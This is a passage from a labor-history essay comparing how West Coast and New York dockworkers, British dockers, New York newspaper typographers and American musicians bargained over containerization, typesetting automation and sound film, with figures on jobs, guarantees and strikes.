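The union made a similar exchange when employers introduced computers and, later, robots. In 2002, employers locked out the workforce for about ten days, and President George W. Bush obtained an injunction to reopen the ports. The ILWU then accepted scanners, satellite tracking and software that would eliminate 400 to 600 clerks' jobs. Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win* reports that the clerks received guaranteed work until retirement and that pensions rose by almost 60 percent. Nearly nine in ten voting members approved the contract.

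The 2008 contract went much further. Its Section 1.72 recognizes that "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" necessarily displace longshore work and workers. In exchange, the union gained jurisdiction over maintaining and repairing the new equipment, except at some listed sites. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) quotes both terms, along with a 2010 ruling in which the contract's arbitrator called them a "quid pro quo". When 72 percent of voting members ratified the contract, no West Coast terminal had automated cargo handling, so the union had again bargained before the technology arrived.

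The TraPac terminal in Los Angeles automated part of its operations in 2014, and Long Beach Container Terminal followed in 2016. At TraPac the union asked for more staff on the automated stacking cranes. The arbitrator refused, noting that the union recognized there was no minimum crew for fully automated equipment.

The union had accepted the employers' right to automate, but in 2019 ILWU Local 13 tried to stop an automation project by appealing its port permit. APM Terminals, part of the Danish shipping group Maersk, needed the coastal development permit for driverless equipment it planned to use at Pier 400 in Los Angeles. The employers called the appeal an "end-run" around a contract the members had ratified, and said the union had never challenged the right to automate in arbitration. The project went ahead, and by 2022 APM was testing equipment on about a quarter of the site.

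The contract that members ratified in 2023 kept the employers' right to automate but attached more conditions. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024) lists minimum crews for terminals that introduce automated equipment, a new job of "automation clerk", and a requirement that remote crane operators work at the port. Employers may not automate placing and removing the locking devices that hold containers together. If an independent arbitrator finds that a project violates the union's jurisdiction, the employer must stop automating until it fixes the violation.

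These terms improved on the 2008 contract even though two automated terminals were already handling about 18 percent of the containers at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Some observers thought the union could have won more. Lloyd's List's *US west coast labour talks* points out that shipping companies were making enormous profits when negotiations opened in May 2022, and that the union spent months talking while it had that advantage.

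The ILWU's leverage has lasted because its members still run much of the equipment and support one another's strikes. In 2012 a strike by a few hundred office clerks disrupted about $1 billion in trade a day at Los Angeles and Long Beach because thousands of dockworkers honored their picket lines. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* reports a 32 percent raise over the six years to 2028 and average earnings of $243,000 for full-time registered workers in 2024. It lists 16,055 registered workers, close to the 1960 figure, though the two counts may not cover the same grades of worker.

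### Did the automated terminals cost jobs?

Each side paid for a study before the 2022 negotiations. The employers commissioned *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry 2022), which found that paid hours rose 31.5 percent between 2015 and 2021 at the two automated terminals, against 13.9 percent at the other terminals in the two ports. Nacht and Henry concluded that automation had added work. The union's longshore division funded *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns 2022), which estimated that automation had eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021, equal to about 4 percent of the ports' 13,000 dockworkers.

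Both results can be correct because they answer different questions. Nacht and Henry report that the automated terminals more than doubled the number of containers they handled, so a 31.5 percent rise in hours means that each container took at least a third less work. Flaming and Burns used hours per container to estimate how many jobs the same traffic would have supported without the machines. They also found that most of the extra containers had come from conventional terminals nearby. If so, some of the added hours at the automated sites would otherwise have gone to longshoremen at those terminals. Nacht and Henry's best reply is that without automation the ports would have lost cargo to Canada and the East Coast, but their comparison of terminals cannot test that.

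Earlier evidence supports the union's view of the direct effect. According to a Port of Los Angeles (2014) document, the union and TraPac agreed that automating TraPac's terminal would likely reduce longshore jobs there by 40 to 50 percent. The county's economic development corporation, LAEDC, simulated a much wider rollout. Even assuming a 10 percent gain in productivity, it projected 3,480 fewer jobs after ten years than without automation if half of the port jobs at risk were automated, and 6,450 fewer if 90 percent were.

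Publicly commissioned studies have been more cautious. The UCLA Labor Center, working for the state of California, found that even terminal operators doubted automation's benefits. The US Government Accountability Office's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) found too little data on the effects of port automation to draw broad conclusions.

The maintenance jobs the union took in 2008, meant to make up for the driving jobs that robots replaced, are especially hard to count. Nacht and Henry left mechanics out of their count of hours. One labor representative told the UCLA researchers that the promise of many new mechanics' jobs was "empty", because few longshore workers had managed to retrain for them.

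## Dockworkers who bargained as containers arrived: the US East Coast and Britain

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts faced the same container ships as those on the West Coast, but their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), kept its large crews for several years longer and then traded them for a guaranteed income. British dockers relied on a national scheme that determined who could work on the docks, and in 1972 they won a promise that no employer would dismiss them against their will. Ports in these three places also differed in ways other than bargaining.

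### Crew sizes, royalties and a guaranteed income

New York's longshoremen also had a union long before the container. The ILA had bargained for them since the 1910s, but they had no control over how many men competed for the work. According to the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Tenth Annual Report 1963-1964*, over 51,000 men were seeking some 20,000 jobs in 1953. Foremen picked their crews from a crowd at the pier, a system called the shape-up, and many foremen took part of a man's wages in return. In 1953 New York and New Jersey created the Commission to drive racketeers off the docks. It ran the hiring halls and kept a register of everyone allowed to work in the port.

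In 1958 New York longshoremen refused to handle containers packed by other workers off the pier. The ILA's 1959 contract let employers use containers, and in 1960 arbitrators decided that shipping lines would pay a royalty on those packed off the pier, from 35 cents to $1 a ton depending on the type of ship.

Crew size took longer to settle. The employers wanted smaller gangs and the ILA refused. A strike in the winter of 1962–63 ended when mediators appointed by President Kennedy persuaded both sides to let the Labor Department study the question. Another strike followed over the next contract. Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a chapter of a history of working-class New York, reports that the union agreed in 1964 to reduce the gangs in stages. In return, the employers guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year to longshoremen who reported regularly to the hiring halls, whether or not there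 was work for them. A charge on each ton of cargo passing through the port covered the cost.

The contract that took effect in October 1968 raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours, a full working year. By then the guarantee was worth over $9,000, and the two sides had agreed to it because containers had reduced the need for labor, according to the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report 1970-1971*. The ILA struck for 56 days that winter to get the contract.

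Containers carried about 3 percent of New York's general cargo in 1966 and over 30 percent in 1969. By the dating used here, the royalty and the first guarantee came early, and the ILA won the full-year guarantee during the spread. The West Coast union, which had signed an early deal in 1960, gave up its job guarantee in 1966, just before the work began to disappear. The ILA raised its guarantee two years later, when both sides could see what containers were doing. This supports the argument for waiting until a technology's effects are visible, although the ILA already had a guarantee to build on.

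New York's employers guaranteed an income to each eligible man, so they carried the risk, unlike under the West Coast's fixed fund. To collect the income, a man had to report every day to one of the Commission's hiring centers and put his identity card into a computer. Some men put in the card and slipped out before the hiring started. One collected more than $8,000 in a year while working as foreman of a city asphalt gang that began at 7 a.m., and another was earning over $300 a week as an ironworker on an office building. But the Commission thought the great majority of claims were legitimate.

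The guarantee far outlasted the technological change that prompted it. Levinson notes that a tax on containers was still financing payments to displaced New York longshoremen in 2005. The occupation shrank, as it did on the West Coast. New York had over 35,000 registered men in 1954 and about 13,000 in 1980. By 1989 some 8,000 longshoremen were moving 50 percent more goods than the 35,000 had. Freeman calls the security of this generation of longshoremen "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism", but finds that New York's unions were generally unable to protect such jobs for the next generation.

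### Did the West Coast keep more of its jobs?

The West Coast's deal seems to have saved more jobs than the East Coast's. The number of registered longshoremen on the West Coast fell by 10 percent between 1960 and 1970. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, according to Air Freight News, it fell from 27,998 to 18,197, or 35 percent.

The Atlantic and Gulf figures in fact cover only the Port of New York. They match the Waterfront Commission's count of longshoremen and checkers, the clerks who tally cargo, for the years beginning July 1960 and July 1970. The later figure also appears to be a misprint, with two digits swapped. In every other year of the Commission's table, the payroll divided by the number of men gives the listed average earnings. For 1970–71 this holds only if the number of men was 18,917, which makes the fall 32 percent.

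Hours worked give a better idea of how much labor each place needed:

| | Around 1960 | 1970 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Coast, registered longshoremen | 16,002 | 14,381 | −10% |
| West Coast, hours worked | 23.8 million | 19.7 million | −17% |
| New York, registered longshoremen and checkers | 27,998 | 18,917 | −32% |
| New York, hours worked | 44.7 million | 32.9 million | −26% |

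The declines on the West Coast and in New York differ by 22 percentage points in registered men but only 9 in hours worked. On the West Coast the number of registered men fell more slowly than the hours, which fits the complaints of men in the hiring halls who were getting three days of work a week. In New York the number of men fell faster than the hours, and by the employers' count the average man there worked about 1,470 hours in 1959 and 1,650 in 1970.

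Much of New York's decline had little to do with containers or the ILA's bargaining. The Commission was still removing the surplus of casual workers it had found in 1953. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report for the Year Ended June 30, 1960* describes the rules, under which the Commission struck off longshoremen who had not worked or looked for work on a minimum number of days in the previous six months. It removed 3,474 men in 1959, although hours worked in the port rose by 1.9 million that year. By 1965–66, when containers still carried little of New York's cargo, the average register had fallen by 4,150, close to half of the decade's total decline. The West Coast union had controlled its own hiring since the 1930s and had no comparable surplus to remove.

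Trade patterns also differed. West Coast cargo doubled during the 1960s, helped by the Vietnam War. New York was losing business to jet aircraft, which by 1967 carried a quarter of the area's foreign trade, and transatlantic passenger liners were disappearing. Some of the port's cargo handling had also moved to companies away from the piers. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor found that its rules did not cover these companies' workers, and it did not gain the power to register them until September 1969.

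Containers also reached New York in large numbers sooner than they reached the West Coast. The port handled almost 7 million tons of containerized cargo in 1969, compared with 8.7 million on the entire West Coast in 1970. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view of Lincoln Fairley, the West Coast union's former research director, that the technology would have come more slowly without the 1960 agreement, "as the East Coast experience has demonstrated". The evidence better supports his view on strikes. The ILA struck in 1962–63, over the 1964 contract, in 1968–69 and in October 1971, while the West Coast had no coastwide strike between 1948 and 1971.

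The pay figures do not clearly favor either strategy. Day-shift earnings were $1.62 higher on the West Coast than on the East and Gulf coasts in 1960 and $1.72 higher in 1970. Fully registered West Coast men averaged $8,626 in 1970. New York longshoremen and checkers averaged $8,068 in the year to September 1970 by the employers' count. The Commission's figure for the year to June, which includes vacation and holiday pay, was $9,791. The 1960 agreement may have helped the West Coast keep some of its jobs, but New York's surplus of casual workers and weaker trade could account for most of the difference.

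### Who packs the containers

The guarantee paid longshoremen for lost work, and the ILA also tried to keep some of that work. The main threat came from consolidators, companies that combined several customers' small shipments into one container at an inland warehouse. The Rules on Containers, which came out of the 1968–69 strike, reserved most packing and unpacking of these mixed loads within 50 miles of a port for ILA members. By 1973 a shipping line that let other workers do this work owed $1,000 per container. A factory could still use its own staff to fill a container with its own goods.

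Truckers and consolidators complained to the NLRB that the ILA was taking work that had never belonged to longshoremen, and the Board agreed. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to send the case back, telling the Board to consider the work longshoremen had done before containers and how the technology had changed it, not only the work now done inland. In 1985 the Court ruled six to three that the rules were a lawful attempt to preserve work.

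The union's victory did not last. In 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulated shipping lines, found that the rules discriminated unfairly among shippers, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision the next year. On the West Coast, a judge had struck down a similar tax on containers within months of the 1972 settlement. In both cases, people who had not signed the contract bore much of the cost and went to court. A job guarantee is less vulnerable to such challenges because the employers who agree to it also pay for it.

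### The 2024 strike and the contract to 2030

The ILA's 2018 agreement with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, barred fully automated terminals and equipment that worked without human involvement. Employers could introduce semi-automated equipment if the two sides agreed on staffing. The dispute was over rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard under software control while a person at a screen handles the final part of some moves.

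In June 2024 the ILA called off national talks, complaining that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks through an automated gate without ILA members. The contract expired on September 30. From October 1 to 3 about 45,000 dockworkers struck at ports from Maine to Texas, the union's first coastwide strike since 1977. They returned to work after the employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, and both sides postponed negotiations on automation. Talks broke down over the cranes in November. In December President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union, and the parties settled in January 2025.

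The new contract runs to September 30, 2030, and still bans fully automated terminals. Employers must now consult the union earlier, while they are still planning to buy equipment. They may add semi-automated cranes if they also hire dockworkers, one per crane according to press accounts. This rule protects total employment only if each crane displaces no more than one worker.

Port operators argued that many terminals have no room to expand and that these cranes let them stack more containers on the same land. Some East Coast terminals had used the cranes for nearly two decades, and the Alliance said work hours there had grown along with the cargo. As with the West Coast employers' study, rising hours at a busy terminal do not show that each container takes as much work as before.

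The ban on full automation was negotiated early, since no East Coast terminal was fully automated in 2018. The West Coast union bargained over robots equally early, but in 2008 it accepted automated terminals. The ILA has kept more control over the pace of automation. But its ban expires with the contract, so its members will have to win it again in 2030, when terminals abroad will have several more years of experience with the machines.

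### Britain's dock labor scheme

Employers and the Transport and General Workers' Union set up Britain's National Dock Labour Scheme in 1947, after years of costly disputes. El-Sahli and Upward (2017) trace the main disputes to underemployment in *Off the Waterfront*. The scheme registered dockers to limit their number and paid them a fee for each day they reported, even if there was nothing to unload. It also topped up their weekly earnings to a national minimum. In exchange, dockers had to attend every day and take whatever work they were given. Some London dockers preferred irregular work at high wages, and strikes continued. By the mid-1960s, a full-time docker earned about 30 percent more than the average male worker.

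The first container ships reached Britain in 1966. A year later a revised scheme gave dockers permanent jobs, replacing daily hiring, and barred unregistered men from dock work at the ports it covered. Dockers could volunteer to leave with generous severance pay. The upstream London docks were hard for large ships to reach and poorly connected by land, so port owners built new container docks downriver at Tilbury and on the south coast at Southampton.

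From January 1968 to April 1970, the unions banned container ships from Tilbury. According to bargaining theory, workers have the most power in this situation, because the money for the new docks had already been spent. The dispute ended with a newly negotiated scheme. A further agreement in 1972 ruled out compulsory redundancy. A docker who refused voluntary severance after his employer went out of business was entitled to dock work with another employer.

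Containers carried 80 percent of the British trade suited to them within ten years of their first appearance. Britain's 1972 guarantee therefore came around the time containers became widespread, much later than the first guarantees on either US coast. It was also the strongest of the three because it protected dockworkers' jobs as well as their incomes.

Meanwhile cargo moved to Felixstowe, an east coast port outside the scheme. Felixstowe had about 130 dockers in 1967, when London had over 13,000, but within a few years it was the country's largest container port. El-Sahli and Upward link the rise of such ports partly to the 1967 scheme. The Tilbury ban and geography gave shipping lines further reasons to go elsewhere, and London's old docks would probably have lost the container trade under any labor rules. All of them except Tilbury closed between 1967 and 1983.

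Cargo handling also shifted within the port of New York, where New Jersey's share of longshore hirings rose from 18 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1989. But the ILA represented the men on both sides of the harbor, and the charge that financed the guarantee applied to cargo throughout the port. The British guarantee covered only the ports in the scheme, so men who followed the work to Felixstowe would have lost its protection.

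Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme in July 1989. Employers made over 7,200 dockers redundant in the next three years, and some ports dismissed their entire registered workforce. Strong bargaining had secured the guarantee for 17 years, but the guarantee depended on a statute that a government could repeal.

### What happened to the dockers

El-Sahli and Upward followed individual dockers through these changes, using census records for about 1 percent of the population of England and Wales. The records link each person's answers from 1971, 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2011. The 1971 records include 397 dockers, all men.

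Dockers were older than other manual workers and much more likely to be classed as unskilled. El-Sahli and Upward therefore used each man's age, education, marital status, region and neighborhood to estimate how likely he was to be a docker. They compared each docker with up to 100 men of the same broad skill class who worked outside the transport industry and had almost the same estimated likelihood. This left 361 dockers and 11,886 similar men, with an average age of 43 in 1971.

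| | Similar men | Dockers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employed in 1981 | 66.6% | 73.4% |
| Unemployed in 1981 | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Employed in 1991 | 41.1% | 40.0% |
| Employed in 2001 | 26.9% | 32.6% |
| Changed occupation, 1971–81 | 70.1% | 45.8% |
| Changed occupation, 1981–91 | 59.7% | 70.9% |

While the guarantee lasted, dockers were more likely than similar men to have a job and about half as likely to be unemployed. After it ended, many more of them changed occupation, but the differences in employment in 1991 and 2001 are small enough to be due to chance. Dockers were no more likely than the men they were matched with to have moved house or to have died by 2011. LSE Business Review's *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (2017), a summary by the same two economists, reports that dockers were more likely to have kept their occupation in 1991, which is the opposite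 of the paper's estimate.

In the raw data, dockers were 17 percentage points less likely than other manual workers to be employed in 1991. Matching greatly narrows this gap, because most of it reflects the dockers' age and lack of qualifications, which would have hurt them with or without containers.

Dock employment fell by almost half between 1971 and 1981, yet dockers kept their jobs because the ports stopped hiring. Of the 36 manual occupations that El-Sahli and Upward could trace over the decade, docking had the lowest rate of new entrants and the sixth-lowest rate of people leaving. Men who were under 30 in 1971 did even better in 1981 than the full group, which is surprising because younger workers usually switch occupation when demand falls. The advantage was smaller in London and Liverpool, largely because more men had retired.

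The study also follows about 400 other port-industry workers, who faced the same collapse without the dockers' guarantee. In 1981 they were no more likely than similar men outside the ports to have a job. From 1991 onward their employment rates were lower than those men's, though the gap is statistically clear only in 2011, when it was 7 percentage points. The contrast with the dockers suggests that the guarantee mattered, but the other port workers did different jobs, so the comparison is imperfect.

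El-Sahli and Upward conclude that the guarantee reduced the long-run harm of the change to these men and did not just postpone it. That conclusion is weakened by the men's age, since the average man in the sample was about 61 when the scheme ended, so for many the guarantee had lasted almost until retirement. The sample is also small, and the estimate for 1991 is consistent with anything from a loss of almost 8 percentage points in employment to a gain of about 5.

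The records also contain no wages, so they cannot show whether the dockers' new jobs paid much less, as is usual for displaced workers in the United States. They begin in 1971, after about a third of the dockers had already gone. Because the census is taken only every ten years, it can miss long spells of unemployment. The comparison group also did very badly, because unskilled men in general lost ground in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s. El-Sahli and Upward claim only that dockers fared "no worse" than such men.

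The districts around the ports did worse than the dockworkers. Between 1961 and 2011, the employment rate fell 4 percentage points more in districts with a major port than elsewhere. Yet people who worked outside transport in those districts in 1971 had almost the same later careers as similar workers in other places. Perhaps the loss fell mainly on people who entered the labor market later and found fewer jobs, though port districts may also have declined for reasons unrelated to shipping.

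## New York newspaper typographers and their veto over automation

The dockworkers' unions accepted containers in exchange for concessions within a few years of first seeing them. New York's newspaper typographers held out against new typesetting methods for 26 years, and from 1965 their contracts gave them an outright veto. In 1974 they agreed to automation in exchange for lifetime jobs. By then, five of the eight papers that had stopped printing during the typographers' longest strike no longer existed.

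### Setting type by hand, by machine and by tape

Typographers, also called printers or compositors, turned a newspaper's copy into type and arranged the type into pages. Most of the type came from the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast each line from molten lead. The rest of the job was handwork that took a six-year apprenticeship to learn.

The New York typographers' union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, dated from 1850 and was known as "Big Six". It had already bargained successfully over one new machine, the Linotype. The *New York Tribune* adopted the Linotype in the 1880s, and the union eventually made the paper's publisher reserve it for members. According to Hochwald's *Cold Type* (1988), operators had to serve an apprenticeship because of that settlement, not because the machine was hard to learn.

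By the 1950s even the foremen in the city's composing rooms belonged to the union. Its members had the right to reset material that arrived ready-made from an outside shop. That rule alone cost the publishers $1.2 million a year, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012).

Two methods threatened this work after the Second World War. In teletypesetting, an operator punched a paper tape that then ran the casting machine. A newspaper that punched its own tape gained only a little speed, but a wire service could punch a story once and sell the tape to newspapers across the country, which then didn't have to type the story again. The Associated Press was among the services selling tape by 1951. The other method, photographic typesetting or "cold type", used no metal, and it saved the most labor once publishers combined it with computers.

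### Keeping the machines out, 1948 to 1961

Parker's *Adapt or Resist?* (2022) gives the fullest account of how Local 6 responded to automation. It argues that a union of one occupation will fight automation because all its members face the same threat. For the years before 1967, it relies heavily on a history by two members of Local 6, so it covers the publishers' side in less depth.

In 1948 the union asked for jurisdiction over photographic typesetting and did not get it. The compromise barred the papers from using any "substitute processes" except during a strike. The exception was probably of little use to the publishers, because a paper that could not run the new equipment in normal times was unlikely to have it ready for a strike. The clause stayed in the contracts of 1950 and 1953. Over those years about 3,000 tape units came into use elsewhere in the country, but none in the composing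 rooms of New York's dailies.

Local 6 therefore bargained early, and its clause dates from 1948. The union partly determined when the new machines spread, because its contracts held them back. The *Times* was still running 160 Linotypes when it converted fully in July 1978.

The union won jurisdiction over both tape and photographic typesetting in March 1955, then made the new equipment expensive to run. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the only paper with an approved tape operation at the time, union members had to punch all the tape and one had to stand by each automatic casting machine. The *Journal* could afford this because the same tape also produced its editions in Chicago, San Francisco and Dallas.

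A 1961 agreement set rules for the whole city:

- A paper had to train twice as many tape operators as it needed, in a 70-week course at full union wages that cost $2,000 a student.
- One journeyman could watch no more than three casting machines.
- Tape operators earned the same as other typographers.
- A paper could not use outside tape without a separate agreement with the union.

A publisher who needed ten operators had to pay twenty people's wages for more than a year before saving any money. By 1962 only papers that printed editions outside New York had found tape worthwhile.

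### The 114-day shutdown and the veto

Bertram Powers, a Linotype operator who became president of Local 6 in 1961, had concluded from earlier newspaper strikes that only a long strike could succeed. On December 8, 1962, the union struck four dailies that Powers considered financially sound. The publishers of four other papers locked out their staff. All eight stopped printing, which put about 17,000 people out of work.

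The publishers wanted to set stock tables from wire-service tape, which was one of several issues. Powers wanted a shorter week and a large raise. He also wanted all the newspaper contracts to expire on the same date, because the Newspaper Guild, the reporters' union, settled first and set the pattern for the other unions. Both sides had the money to hold out. Most of the papers had strike insurance, and typographers across the country voted by almost three to one to pay 3 percent of their earnings into the strike fund.

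The shutdown lasted 114 days. The papers won the right to use tape for about two-thirds of the material they had wanted to set that way. They promised that nobody would lose a job because of it and agreed in principle to share the savings. Powers got the common expiration date and a raise of $12.63 a week. The raise was $3.43 more than the publishers had offered before the strike and about a third of what the union was asking for when the talks broke down.

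In 1965 Local 6 won much more without a full strike. Its members stopped work at three papers by holding "chapel meetings", which were union meetings in the composing room during working hours. The resulting contract prohibited any automated equipment that the local and its national union had not approved. It also required publishers to pay all their direct savings from outside tape into a union fund, which left speed as the only reason to use it.

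Hold-up theory predicts that an employer will stop investing when a union can claim the whole return. Dorothy Schiff of the *New York Post* gave up on a typesetting computer after the union asked for only half of the wages the computer would save. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that the Newspaper Guild was almost as worried as the publishers, since its members would be out of work if more papers closed. In 1965 the Guild struck the *Times* for 25 days, demanding its own veto over automation, but did not win one.

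### How the veto lost its force

The veto depended on the papers being unable to publish without the typographers, as was the case for some years. Local 6 kept the clause in 1967 after chapel meetings took up 15 hours of each working day at the *Daily News*, and again in 1970 after meetings took up 17 hours a day at the *Times*.

The *Long Island Star-Journal* told Local 6 in 1967 that it would go out of business unless it could cut costs by automating. The union refused and struck the paper on March 16, 1968. The paper never reopened, so the union's veto over automation did not protect the jobs there.

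Meanwhile cold type was improving in cities where the union could not block it. In September 1973 Powers went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice to look at a photographic typesetter. Asked whether the machine was worthwhile, a salesman said it would make union printers irrelevant.

The contracts containing the veto expired that year, and the papers tried to remove it. Courts ordered Local 6 to stop its slowdowns at the *Times* and the *News*. By the time the union got the orders lifted in spring 1974, the *News* had staff from outside the union running photographic machines. After 19 days of renewed slowdowns, management used the machines to set the paper. Powers destroyed one of the resulting plates, police arrested him for trespass, and the printers were soon off the job. Parker calls this a wildcat strike, while Freeman calls it a lockout.

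The *News* kept publishing, printing as many as two million copies a day, according to *Vanity Fair*. In 1963 ten newspaper unions had stood together behind the printers, though the other unions' members resented the typographers' much larger strike pay. This time the other unions' members crossed the picket line. Helen Zalph, a *News* printer interviewed in 1981 for History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, remembered that some of them also did the printers' work, and that it "looked very dangerous whether we would get back at all".

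### What the 1974 contract gave

The printers settled in less than three weeks. The terms were generous, although the strike suggested that the printers had little bargaining power left. The contract with the *Times* and the *News* ran for eleven years and guaranteed a job for life to every regular employee and full-time substitute, even if the parties never signed another contract. The guarantee covered 1,785 people, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Each also got a six-month paid leave. The contract improved pensions and offered early-retirement bonuses of up to $15,000 according to Parker, or $2,500 according to Freeman.

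In return, the papers could automate as they liked, drop old work rules, ignore seniority in assigning and retraining people, and shrink the workforce by attrition.

The typographers' votes show how little they had wanted to sell before this:

| Contract | What it did about automation | Share in favor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1948 | Allowed new processes only during a strike | 59.5% |
| 1955 | Won jurisdiction but approved no machines | 91.6% |
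| 1961 | Allowed in-house tape under strict manning rules | 51.7% |
| 1963 | Allowed some outside tape | 59.2% |
| 1965 | Gave the union a veto | 94.0% |
| 1970 | Kept the veto | 97.3% |
| 1974 | Allowed everything, with jobs for life | 96.1% |

Members had voted down each of the 1948, 1961 and 1963 deals before narrowly accepting a settlement. The 1974 contract was the only one that allowed automation and passed easily. By then the *News* had shown that it could print without the typographers, so fear may explain some of the 96 percent vote in favor.

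The publishers probably paid so much because only one of them had shown that it could put out a paper without the printers. The *Times* needed four more years to convert. A lifetime job guarantee also costs less each year as people retire, and eleven years without a strike over machines was worth a good deal to papers that had been through the strike of 1962–63.

### Would an early sale have won more?

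If the typographers had given up their veto earlier, those still working in 1974 would probably have gotten less. In 1948 the veto had little bargaining value, because in-house tape saved little labor and nobody was yet setting newspapers by computer. The West Coast dockworkers, who did make a deal early, got a guarantee with a fixed budget and lost it six years later. A deal like theirs would also have covered only the typographers employed when it was signed. A typographer who finished an apprenticeship in 1961 at age 24 was 37 when the lifetime guarantee arrived and could expect it to last into the next century. One printer covered by it was still on the *Times* payroll in 2012.

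However, typographers elsewhere got similar guarantees. APWU (2003) describes how printers at the *Washington Post*, where some sections had already switched to cold type, signed a deal for lifetime jobs in the same year. About a fifth of those with regular positions took a buyout. Detroit's newspaper printers also had lifetime guarantees, and CWA, the union that later absorbed the typographers, reports that about 90 of them were eventually offered early retirement with $70,000. Washington's printers got the guarantee while letting cold type in, so New York's long resistance was not what won it. The resistance did keep composing rooms full for more years and preserved places for young printers that an earlier attrition deal would have closed. Small locals could do worse, as the typographers at the Missouri daily had.

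The typographers' gains have to be weighed against the papers that closed. New York had seven citywide dailies in 1962 and three by mid-1967. The *Mirror* closed first, and *Time*'s "Settlement in New York" said the long strike had hastened its end. The *Herald Tribune* came out of the strike with 92,000 fewer readers and an annual payroll $1.26 million higher. In 1966 it merged with the *Journal-American* and the *World-Telegram*, and the combined paper closed in May 1967. The *Star-Journal* also closed, bringing the number of lost titles to five.

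Local 6 can't be blamed for all five closures. Several papers were weak before 1962, and television was taking their advertising. The merged paper was struck before its first issue, and the last big obstacle was a vote by the pressmen, who had their own union. The *Star-Journal* is the clearest case against the veto, because it asked for automation as a condition of staying open. Automation would have eliminated most of the typographers' jobs there, but it might have saved those of reporters, pressmen and drivers, who had no vote on Local 6's contract.

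The union would probably have had much more leverage selling its veto in 1967 than in 1948 or 1974. By 1967 the publishers badly wanted computers and still could not print without the union. A sale then might have saved the *Star-Journal*, but Powers would have had trouble getting it past the members, who were approving the veto by margins of more than ten to one.

A stronger position might also have won the union lasting control over the new work, which the 1974 contract did not provide. Hiring stopped that year. By 1981, according to Zalph, the *News* had half as many printers doing almost twice the work. The printers formally kept jurisdiction, but reporters now typed stories directly into the computer, and nobody could tell when a reporter corrected a proof. In the days of hot metal, anyone but a printer who touched type was chased off the floor. Hochwald found that the new computer jobs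 went to Guild members or to people without a union. The two unions planned a merger that might have brought the work under one contract, but the typographers' executive board rejected it in 1981.

Bolshevik Tendency's *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020), a hostile account from the far left, calls such attrition clauses "deadly". It reports that the national union had 103,000 active members in 1960 and under 50,000 when it merged into the Communications Workers in the 1980s. New York's typographers had accepted the prospect of a shrinking union in 1974 to keep their own jobs.

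### Wapping, 1986

London's newspaper printers were still setting type in hot metal when Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, moved its papers to a computerized plant at Wapping, in east London, on January 24, 1986. The company had prepared the move in secret, and it dismissed about 5,500 production and clerical staff. Murdoch did not lose a day's production, according to DT Next's *Game-changers*, an article by a Cornell University labor scholar. New York's *Daily News* had also been able to publish without its printers in 1974, but it signed a settlement that kept them on. News International never took its workers back or recognized their unions again, according to Marx Memorial Library's *Wapping Dispute*.

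The Cornell article blames the unions for resisting when they could have negotiated a gradual change, as the West Coast dockworkers did. But according to a historians' forum reported by History & Policy (2011), the union leaders tried to find a settlement throughout the dispute, while Murdoch, who had government support, was in no hurry for one. Tony Dubbins, who led the typographers' union at the time, goes further in *Wapping was never about technology* and argues that the aim was to break the unions. If so, offering to accept the machines would not have saved the jobs once the new plant was ready. The printers had their chance to bargain over the machines earlier, while the papers still needed them.

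## Musicians: sound film, the 1942 recording ban and streaming

New York's typographers spent decades bargaining over one change in how they worked, while American musicians faced several in the same century. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), founded in 1896 before any of these technologies spread, represented them throughout. It lost badly to sound film, won royalties by refusing to make records, and signed terms for digital music before there was much of it.

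### Sound film

About 20,000 musicians worked in American movie theaters in 1928, most of them accompanying silent films. *The Jazz Singer*, the first successful talking picture, had opened in October 1927, and theaters that bought sound equipment no longer needed an orchestra. Nearly half of the country's movie theaters had converted by 1929, according to Daily Kos' *September 3 The Day the Pictures Spoke*, a short labor-history item that gives no source for the figure. The evidence on jobs is better. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, quotes a 1931 federal estimate that 9,885 theater musicians, about half of the total, lost their jobs in the two years when sound spread fastest. The Depression began around the same time, so sound may not explain every loss.

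The union anticipated the threat, and its 1928 convention dealt mainly with talking pictures. A 2 percent levy on members paid for a defense fund. *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, published by the New York local, Local 802 AFM, puts the fund at $1.5 million by the end of that year, which looks too high for the date. Exhibitors Herald-World (1929), a cinema trade paper, put the number of contributors at 30,000. To raise $1.5 million at 2 percent, each would have had to earn $2,500 in well under a year, more than most Americans earned in twelve months.

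The union spent the money on advertising, which began in earnest only in late 1929. Time's *Weber v. Robots* describes a cartoon of a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog, which ran in some 600 newspapers. By then the trade paper counted 5,000 musicians out of work, and Joseph Weber, the union's president, estimated 10,000. In 1930 the union set up a Music Defense League, which spent over $500,000 urging the public to demand live players, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*.

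The campaign depended on audiences, who liked the talkies. The film companies needed the AFM members who recorded the soundtracks, but the union did not call them out on strike. A strike might have failed too, since the studios needed few players and thousands were looking for work. The union never won national terms that kept orchestras in theaters.

### The recording bans of 1942 and 1948

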